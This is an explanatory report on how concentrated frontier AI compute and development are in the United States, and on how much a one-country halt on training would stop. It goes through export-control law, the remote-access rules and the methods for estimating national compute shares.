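# How concentrated frontier AI development is in single countries, and what one national halt would stop

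## The question: what would one country's halt stop?

The AI frontier is the set of most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A few companies and institutes, called frontier developers, train models at or near it. Most are American, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some way behind. American firms also design most of the chips these models depend on and own most of the data centres that house them. People who fear the technology and people who fear falling behind in it both have reason to ask how much of the world's AI progress would stop if the United States alone forbade its companies to build more powerful models.

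### Compute, training and running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is in practice billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In training, software adjusts the weights over and over so that the network scores better at some task. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI that surpasses humans, remarks that the weights are perhaps "grown" or "found" rather than crafted. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

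Both need compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips. Developers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that it places near the frontier of its time. Aguirre estimates very roughly that a thousand Nvidia H100 chips perform 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, they would take about 46 days to train DeepSeek-R1, and a single chip would take well over a century.

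The H100 is also the usual unit of computing power. A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. Counting in H100e lets analysts add up different makers' chips, but it leaves out memory, software and the wiring between chips. Training a large model requires very fast connections among thousands of chips, so 100,000 H100e in one building can do work that would be difficult or impossible for the same number spread over a hundred sites.

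### From chip to model

Suppose an American developer with no data centres of its own sets out to train a new model. Nvidia, in California, most likely designed the chips it will use, though AMD, Google and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Nvidia contracts out its manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the vast majority of the relevant chips, according to Aguirre in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay. The machines that etch them all come from one firm, ASML of the Netherlands. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog essay about a proposal for slowing AI, lists Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few other chip manufacturers.

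The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which supplies electricity, cooling and a network. A large data centre can draw as much power as a power plant generates. The owner is usually one of the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that these five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some hyperscalers train their own models, and most also rent computing power to others over the internet, which is the cloud business.

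So the developer in the example signs a rental contract, often for years ahead and for large sums. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The developer's engineers then use the chips remotely to run experiments, train the model and test it. This produces a file of weights, which they can copy to other data centres to serve customers on several continents.

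By then the model has relied on an American chip design, a Taiwanese factory, Dutch machines and a data centre that may be in Texas or the Persian Gulf. A government that wanted to prevent it could act on the developer, the cloud company, the building or the supply of chips. Few governments have power over more than one of these, but the United States has at least some power over all of them.

### Where the idea of a halt comes from

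A national halt here means a legal ban by one country on training models more capable than today's. It would leave existing models running. An allied halt is the same ban adopted together by the United States and the countries that make or host AI hardware.

The idea of a national halt comes from plans to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several of these plans start with national laws because a parliament can bind companies on its own territory this year, while a treaty requires rivals to agree and then check on one another. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, begins with "New institutions, legislation, and policies that countries should implement immediately" and leaves international institutions to its second phase. Its executive summary does not base any argument on how concentrated AI development is in single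 countries.

Aguirre wants the "jurisdictions hosting AI systems" to cap the computation that goes into any model, and he thinks the caps could be enforced because of an "extremely tight and bottle-necked supply chain". He argues that checking compliance would need the cooperation of only "a handful of large companies". Scher and colleagues likewise count on "the concentrated chip supply chain" to track new chips, and they call the United States and China "the centers of most frontier AI development". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes the dependence of frontier work on "a very specific supply chain" as a significant source of leverage. The essay expresses more hope for domestic regulation than for international restraint, though not much for either.

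These writers want more than a halt by one country. Aguirre concedes that a local ban "can generally be circumvented by changing location", and wants at least the United States and China to agree on a prohibition. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that delays superintelligence by a decade, also depends on action by both governments, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group recommending "an international deal between all major world powers". But even under this plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what it did. National law is therefore needed with or without a treaty, and a country could end up using it alone because the other side refused to sign or a treaty broke down.

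In public argument, a one-country halt comes up mostly as something pause supporters are accused of wanting. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter proposes a mutual, verified pause and an opponent keeps hearing a proposal that America stop while China races ahead. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter protests, and quotes the activist group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger to that effect. They may well be right to reject it as a policy. How much it would achieve is a separate question, and a government could also use the answer to judge how much it has to lose, or to offer, before it negotiates.

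### The argument and its rival

The case that a halt by one country would do a great deal runs as follows.

1. The United States holds most of the world's frontier capacity: the leading developers, the main chip designers and most of the compute, of which Epoch AI estimates that 72% has ended up there since 2022.
2. A national halt would switch that capacity off for frontier work, because the developers, their staff and most of their data centres are subject to American law.
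3. Developers elsewhere could not soon replace it. They have far fewer chips, and they would lose the American research and products from which they learn.
4. A halt by the United States alone would therefore greatly slow AI progress in the whole world.

The argument is reasonable. It assumes only that large amounts of compute matter and take years to build, not that foreign developers are incompetent.

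The rival argument focuses on the leader's advantage over the next competitor and treats national totals as irrelevant. Scher and colleagues judge that a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think that even an agreement that included China, if it had no global enforcement, would be undermined by the next closest actor, probably within a couple of years. On this view, other developers would carry on after the front-runners halted. Chinese developers already have the staff and the methods, and they would have a strong motive to go further than the point where the Americans stopped. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone, partly because American companies might move abroad or put their existing chips to better use.

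Leahy and Alfour, who write for ControlAI, "believe that it is good for countries to ban ASI unilaterally" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. They object to a country giving up computing power and existing AI systems, which have military and economic uses, in the hope that others will follow. A national halt as defined above falls between these two measures. It would leave data centres and today's models alone, but it would bar the next model long before anyone could call it superintelligent.

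Company leaders have used reasoning much like the rival argument. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that a perceived need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Similarly, the paper argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer.

### Why three-quarters of compute is not three-quarters of progress

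The four steps rely on the unstated assumption that progress falls in proportion to capacity, so that losing roughly three-quarters of the compute would mean losing three-quarters of the progress. There are several reasons to doubt this. Some suggest the loss of progress would be larger, and others suggest it would be smaller.

Developers use much of their compute to serve customers, and those chips are not available for research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of what a pause between two rival powers would require, assumes that the leading developer puts half its compute into research on stronger models and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. These figures are scenario inputs, not measurements. A country's share of all compute equals its share of frontier research only if developers everywhere divide their chips in the same way.

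More compute also brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model the pace of research, at a given level of capability, rises with research compute raised to a power ε, and he sets ε at one half. Quadrupling the compute then only doubles the pace. The same rule can be run backwards. If a halt removed three-quarters of the world's research compute, and if the rest worked as one pooled effort with equally good researchers, the remaining pace would be

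(1/4)^ε = (1/4)^½ = ½.

Half the pace would remain, compared with a quarter under the proportional assumption (ε = 1). This result depends on the exponent, which Gan assumes and does not estimate. It also depends on pooling, which is plainly unrealistic because developers outside the United States belong to different companies and countries, and many of them compete. Under the same rule, a single follower with one-sixteenth of the halted leader's research compute would advance at a quarter of the leader's pace.

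That makes comparing individual developers more informative than comparing countries. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, states, "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." CSIS focuses on whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans. By that standard, the American total is less meaningful because several rival companies split it and repeat much of one another's work. The Chinese total is also less meaningful if it is spread over many firms.

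Progress also comes from better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of about a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a developer with a ninth of the chips it needs today would have enough in two years. But many of the discoveries behind this trend were American, so it might not continue at the same speed if the American laboratories stopped.

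The main reason to think a halt would gain more time than the lag, the time by which one developer trails another, is that the follower would lose a leader to learn from. Some of a follower's speed comes from copying, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. Gan models a follower that is six months behind and takes twelve months to catch a halted leader. He took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to them, so the twelve months is an assumption, not a finding. For both figures to hold in his model, about 81% of the follower's progress at the start would have to come from the leader's knowledge. If Chinese developers depend on American work less than that, they would catch up sooner.

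The delay from a halt also depends on how fast developers outside it advance after they catch up. This is the remaining pace, expressed as a fraction of the frontier's pace before the halt. The six months in the rival argument is the time until another developer reaches the point where the Americans stopped, while the four-step argument is mainly about the pace after that. A Chinese company could match the frozen American models within a year and then advance at half the old pace, so each further advance would arrive later than it would have without the halt. In that case, both arguments would be right about the part of the delay they describe.

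## Four meanings of AI capacity being "in" a country

The claim that the United States holds most of the world's frontier AI capacity can mean four things. A country's location share is the part of the world's compute that is physically there, its ownership share is the part that companies based there own anywhere, and its use share is the part that its developers use, including what they rent. If an American cloud company owns 10,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and rents them to a French developer, the chips count toward the location share of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the American ownership share and the French use share. The fourth meaning is legal reach, which is what a government can lawfully stop, at home or abroad. Legal reach does not divide into national shares, because several governments can have it over the same chips, as the UAE, the United States and France do in this example.

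Published figures mostly measure ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset built from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Anthropic and OpenAI each own no more than a small part of the compute they use, so most of Anthropic's appears under Amazon and Google, and most of OpenAI's under Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist AI cloud company CoreWeave. This hardly affects the American total, since these developers and cloud companies are all American. It matters more for China, because chips that a Chinese company rents abroad count as someone else's. The dataset does not record where chips are located, although Epoch AI notes that American hyperscalers often build in other countries. A separate Epoch AI dataset shows the location of many large AI data centres, but it covers only a minority of the world's estimated AI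 compute.

### Powers over land, companies and technology

A government's clearest power is over its own territory. Congress could ban a training run in Texas no matter who owned the chips, and officials could inspect the building. Malaysia and the UAE have the same power over data centres within their borders.

Governments can also regulate what their own companies and citizens do abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a statute imposing a halt would have to state clearly that it covers foreign data centres and foreign subsidiaries. There is a narrow precedent in section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, which restricts the services Americans may provide to certain foreign weapons programmes. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*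 (2026) reports that Washington lifted a missile-related part of this restriction for the UAE in July 2026.

The most unusual US power extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery, even if the goods never pass through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, enforces this through a family of rules that lawyers call the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9 of the regulations. A separate test covers foreign goods that contain American parts, and it normally exempts those with only a little American content.

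A powerful AI chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with American design software and machines falls under section 734.9(h) of the US export rules, which applies to destinations worldwide (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The chip remains under American export law after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a Malaysian firm then sells that server to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, the firm needs a licence from Washington, even though no American takes part in the sale. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

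BIS has both extended and relaxed these controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two product rules, and the same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China to case-by-case review. Export rules govern who may receive a chip, but they do not prohibit an American company from training a larger model on chips it already has, so a national halt would need a separate law.

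### The remote-access gap

Export law developed to control things that cross borders, but a customer who rents computing power over the internet receives no chip. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity this way was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

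The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as export controls on China tightened. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* still described offshore renting by Chinese customers as generally permitted, so it left such renting out of its estimate of smuggling.

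Congress tried to close the gap by statute. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote use. It had not become law by mid-November, and BIS went ahead without it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to customers from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. An operator also needs a licence to start renting chips it has already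 installed to such customers, and operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. At the rough speed Aguirre gives for an H100, 750 of them could do the training computation of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model of early 2025, in about two months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty-five times larger, would take them over four years, so the permitted amount is far too small for very large runs. A customer cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting its work between sites, because sites that operate as one pool are counted together.

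The rule also has legal weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, particularly since BIS had supported a bill to grant that authority. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already required a licence where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reported on 1 December that BIS was urging companies that had read those rules more narrowly to report themselves. The new rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

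For a halt, the more important limit is which customers the rule covers. Under section 744.24, a British, Indian, Japanese or Emirati developer can rent any amount of compute, provided it is not training models for a Chinese company or supplying them to one. The licence requirement also applies only to hardware in foreign data centres, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The rule was written to keep American computing power from one group of countries, so a government that wanted to stop all frontier training would need a different rule.

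### Five cases

The table gives the location, owner and user in five cases where these are not obvious. It takes more explanation to say which governments could stop frontier training in each case.

| Case | Where it stands | Who owns it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon data centre in the Gulf | UAE | American company | Customers from many countries |
| Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant | Malaysia | Malaysian company | Chinese company |
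| Google DeepMind | Headquarters in London, chips wherever Alphabet keeps them | American parent | British by headquarters, American by parent |
| Huawei chip with Taiwan-made parts | China | Chinese company | Chinese developer |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Any suitable computer | Whoever has that computer | Whoever runs the model |

The UAE could use its territorial law to stop a training run at an Amazon data centre there. Without using export law, the United States could also stop the run by ordering Amazon, an American company, not to rent out chips for frontier training anywhere. If the tenant were American, the United States could order the tenant to stop as well, again without export law.

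A US halt would need export law to reach an Emirati-owned site. G42, the UAE's main AI company, leads the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). If Washington ordered the partners out, the building and the chips would stay. A rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued in July lets the UAE government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) reports that the approved companies include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 lose their approved status on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the bureau decides otherwise. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule does not explain what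 becoming American would involve. Washington can therefore limit G42's future chip supply, but it has much less power over the chips already there.

American power is weaker still over the Malaysian data centre. Malaysia could stop the training under its own law, and China could order its company to stop. The United States can act only through the American technology in the chips, because the site is abroad and neither the owner nor the tenant is American. Since November it has been able to require a licence for the rental and refuse to grant one. It can also refuse to license new chips, because Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, for which most buyers without an American parent now need a licence. But an operator that ignored the United States could keep using its existing chips until they wore out. The penalty BIS names for existing providers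 who fail to apply is "future export restrictions", which would hurt an expanding cloud company far more than one that planned no further purchases.

Google DeepMind counts as British by laboratory location and American by chip ownership. Epoch AI says that DeepMind presumably uses mostly compute owned by its parent, Alphabet, and that Alphabet divides its chips between DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers. The British government could forbid DeepMind's London staff to direct a training run, but it could not switch off Alphabet's chips in other countries or stop Alphabet's employees in California from continuing the work. The United States could stop both the chips and the Californian staff by binding Alphabet, and could reach the London laboratory by requiring Alphabet to make its subsidiaries comply. If use share follows the ultimate parent, as the export rules do, DeepMind's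 use counts as American. This is the better convention for judging an American halt.

The Huawei chip is in China by location, ownership and use, but other governments have power over its manufacture. If a Taiwanese factory makes the chip's processor, Taiwan can forbid the sale under its own law. The United States can also forbid it under the foreign direct product rule if the factory uses American technology. Huawei has been on the Entity List, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's register of restricted foreign companies, since 2019. A buyer could hide behind a front company, so the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and packaging firms. They require a factory to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule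 removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers linked to China. These powers all apply before delivery. Once the chip is running in a Chinese data centre, American law may still forbid its use, but only China can stop the training.

An open-weight model is the hardest to place in any country because anyone can copy its weights. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it excluded publicly available weights, as the researcher Lennart Heim explained that month on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The US Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that the rescission also removed the weights control and the foreign direct product rule attached to it.

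A government could forbid a company on its territory to publish its next model. Once a model is on thousands of computers, each government can control only the copies and users within its reach. Training a downloaded model into a more capable one at the frontier still takes many chips, so governments' powers over chips and data centres apply to that training as to any other.

### Which meaning suits which question

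Location share is useful for questions about electricity, building permits and physical danger. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two data-centre zones in the UAE even though they belonged to Amazon, an American company, and EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon said in September it could not restore data held only in one of them. Ownership share is better for asking who pays for AI infrastructure and who chooses the tenants. Use share comes closest of the three to measuring frontier research, though it also counts chips that serve customers.

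An invented example shows how far the measures can differ for a halt. Suppose the world had 100 equally fast chips, all of them working on frontier training:

- 50 stand in the United States, and American companies own and use them.
- 10 stand in the United States and belong to American companies, but foreign developers rent them.
- 15 stand abroad, and American companies own and use them.
- 5 stand abroad and belong to American companies, but foreign developers rent them.
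- 20 stand abroad, and foreign companies own and use them.

The American location share is 60%, the use share 65% and the ownership share 80%. A halt covering only American territory would stop 60 chips, and one covering only American developers, wherever they worked, would stop 65. A halt covering both would stop 75, and also forbidding American cloud companies to rent out chips for frontier training anywhere would raise this to 80. The remaining 20 would be subject at most to export rules, which could slow their replacement but could hardly switch them off.

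With the same distribution of chips, a halt could therefore stop very different amounts of work depending on how Congress worded it. To predict the effect of a ban, a government needs to know what work the chips are used for and whether the ban would bind the people doing it. Location matters less, because an American developer in Abu Dhabi can be under American law, while a ban written only for American developers would not cover a foreign tenant in Texas. Location would matter more if the host government disagreed with the halt. Amazon's managers would have to obey Washington, but the UAE could take over the data centre and let someone else run the chips.

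## How national shares of AI compute are estimated

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers infer where the chips are and who owns them. They use announcements of new data centres, chipmakers' accounts, customs records, satellite images and, for smuggled chips, indictments and press investigations. Estimates of the United States' share agree fairly well, at 70 to 75% of the world's compute. Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the methods count, and some from guesses that nobody can yet check.

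### Counting data centres one by one

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a census of large AI systems built from public reports. It covers systems on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's largest system at the time. The researchers ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day steps, and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This gave about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also used the Top500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

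The dataset grew to 825 entries. Before calculating national shares, the researchers removed 99 entries that were mostly below the size threshold, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be a single cluster, 15 doubtful ones and 113 that were only planned. The remaining 470 included about 390 that opened since 2019. In March 2025, the United States hosted around 75% of their combined performance and China around 15%.

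Those shares are based on 16-bit performance. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones. The Chinese systems in the census equal about 190,000 H100s by 16-bit speed but only 110,000 by 8-bit speed, which is the basis for H100e. The American systems equal 850,000 H100e, so China's share of the census by this measure is at most 11%. This is probably because more of the Chinese chips gain little or nothing from shorter numbers.

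A bigger worry is the census's low and uneven coverage. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it captures 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. It includes 20 to 37% of the H100s Nvidia made before 2025, under 4% of Google's own AI chips (TPUs) and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. It covers 43% of Meta's compute and none of Apple's. Missing most of the TPUs makes the American share too low, while missing most of the China-market chips makes the Chinese share too low.

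The researchers still consider the national shares reliable because their data also covers 10 to 20% of Chinese capacity, judging by a total from the market research firm IDC. But differences in coverage within that range could distort the shares considerably. Suppose the census had found 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's. China's true share would then be about 25%. If the American and Chinese figures were swapped, it would be about 8%. Coverage also varies over time, and the researchers could not tell whether a jump in China's share to about 40% at the start of 2022 was real.

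The census measures location share, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Japan count as Japanese.

### Estimating a single site from its buildings and power supply

Owners often announce a data centre without giving the number of chips, so researchers estimate it from the power supply. Colossus, a data centre in Tennessee owned by the American developer xAI, used about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips in March 2025, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Dividing a site's power capacity by a figure like this gives a rough chip count. Pilz and colleagues did the reverse, calculating power from chip counts, and their results closely matched the owners' figures where these existed, with a correlation of 0.97.

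Satellite images help to show how much of a site has been built. At a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, which OpenAI rents, an analysis firm estimated each building's capacity at 32,000 H100s and 48 megawatts, and images from December 2024 appeared to show five finished buildings. Five full buildings would hold about 160,000 chips, but Epoch AI, which maintains the census, entered only 100,000 because a finished building may still be empty. In its notes, it describes the evidence as almost entirely inference and rumour.

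The estimate also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's entries allow about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, but a little under one kilowatt per H100e for a newer Nvidia chip, the GB200. A 48-megawatt building could therefore hold 32,000 H100e or about 50,000, depending on which chips are inside, and a photograph of the roof would not show which.

Site estimates are most useful where owners publish little. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Such estimates help analysts judge whether a Chinese developer has enough chips in one place for a very large training run. Estimating national shares this way would require the same work on hundreds of sites, some of which have not been found.

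A cruder method is to count cloud regions, the locations where cloud companies offer data centres to customers. Researchers at Oxford have used such counts to distinguish a "compute north", whose cloud regions have chips suited to training, from a "compute south", whose chips are better suited to running finished models. The counts are easy to check because they rely on information that cloud companies give their customers. But a region with a thousand chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, and private data centres such as xAI's are left out. The counts can therefore show whether a government has any territorial power over AI compute, but not what percentage of the world's compute is in its country.

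### How the UAE came to have more compute than the world

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by a data-centre company, used the same Epoch AI dataset and put the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100e. That is more than all the AI chips sold worldwide, which totalled just over 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's first count, published in January 2026.

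The mistake in the ranking evidently came from including planned systems, which Pilz and colleagues removed before they calculated national shares. In Epoch AI's entries from mid-2025, four sites in the UAE add up to about 22.8 million H100e, and all four are listed as "Planned". The largest, at 20 million, is the second phase of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which its backers hoped to finish in 2030. Epoch AI guessed its performance from the announced power capacity and the likely efficiency of chips at that date. The other three are two phases of Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project on the same campus, and a smaller site for Microsoft.

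Adding the entries together also counts the same buildings more than once, because the dataset lists Stargate UAE's phases as stages of the larger campus. The total would therefore be too high even as a forecast for 2030. It is also hard to reconcile with the ranking's count of about 188,000 AI chips in the UAE, since each chip would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s.

Other countries' positions have the same fault, because a country with many announced data centres and few existing ones does very well in this kind of ranking. South Korea's 5.1 million H100e matches a single planned three-gigawatt site. India is listed with 1.2 million, almost all of it from one data centre that the company Reliance planned for 2027. China is seventh with 400,000, although Chinese companies already owned far more working chips than Indian companies did.

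### Why Chinese official totals are not comparable

Chinese governments and companies publish their own totals, but Pilz and colleagues found that they could rarely use these in place of a census that misses most systems. Announcements often omit the type and number of chips. Some zones give one total for several separate campuses, and some sources count server racks, which cannot easily be converted into chips.

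The most damaging omission from a performance claim is the precision of the operations, meaning how many bits represent each number. Suppose a city announces a computing centre with 1,000 petaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. The centre is equivalent to 500 H100s if these are 8-bit operations, 1,000 if they are 16-bit, and about 2,000 if they are 32-bit. Adding up announcements from fifty cities without knowing the precision each city used gives a total with no clear meaning.

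This problem also occurs outside China. The Malaysian company YTL announced a system with more than 300 exaflops, which would equal 300,000 H100s if the figure counted 16-bit operations. Epoch AI worked out from the announced speed of each server rack that YTL must have meant 4-bit operations, and recorded the system as about 39,000 H100e. It could do this only because YTL had named the chip.

Chinese owners also have reasons to publish less. Announcements of new supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to American sanctions, and China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

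### Counting the chips sold

A different approach starts with the chipmakers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a dataset of estimated chip sales by each of the main designers. For Nvidia, the largest, Epoch takes the AI chip revenue the company reports each quarter, splits it between chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by that model's estimated price.

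A simple example is the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI puts sales to China at almost $18 billion between the chip's launch in 2024 and its ban in April 2025. At about $12,000 each, that is about 1.5 million chips. An H20 performs about 15% as many operations a second as an H100, so the total is about 225,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 1,495,352 chips and 223,658 H100e, which is the same result with more precision than the inputs justify. Reported prices ranged from $10,000 to $15,000, which would give between 180,000 and 270,000 H100e.

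Nvidia's shipment figures provide a good check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is close for an outside estimate. But a Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the model's total is still about 850,000 H100e below Nvidia's after counting the extra Hoppers. This gap is about 4% of the world's stock, but nearly as large as all the compute Chinese companies are known to own.

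Evidence about other chip makers is thinner. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and from a model of what each chip costs to make. Amazon has disclosed a figure for one of its chips. Epoch AI has no comparable figures for Huawei, so it combines outside analysts' estimates of Huawei's chip volumes. Because Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China, the estimate of China's total now depends most on this weaker evidence.

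Epoch AI handles uncertain inputs with a Monte Carlo simulation. It runs the calculation many times, drawing each of these inputs at random from a plausible range, and reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles. Its estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the world's AI compute by dividing each chipmaker's sales among the largest buyers. China's share is relatively easy to estimate because nearly all of Huawei's chips went there, as did nearly all the Nvidia and AMD chips designed to comply with export rules. The explorer estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American hyperscalers. This figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies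 rent abroad.

This percentage is a share of a world total of about 20 million H100e, which follows from Epoch AI's estimate that Google has around 5 million, or roughly a quarter. The total includes some chips that were not yet working, because Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker records the sale. That can be when the chip reaches a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months after the finished server arrives.

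### Following the chips through customs

Ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in. Customs records can help, because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan and normally cross at least one border to reach the United States or China. On 27 October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates that combine worldwide customs data with estimates of domestic production. By these estimates, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

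The American figure is close to the 71% that five American hyperscalers own, but this is partly a coincidence. The customs method counts chips by location, so it assigns the hyperscalers' data centres abroad to the host countries and includes chips in the United States that belong to smaller or foreign firms.

The main difficulty is that customs categories do not separate out AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses a category of processors as a stand-in and gives world imports under it as $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware over roughly the same period was $38.9 billion, so most of that trade was in other products, such as processors for ordinary computers. Analysts have to identify the AI chips using prices, routes and knowledge of who makes what, and servers that pass through several countries can be counted more than once.

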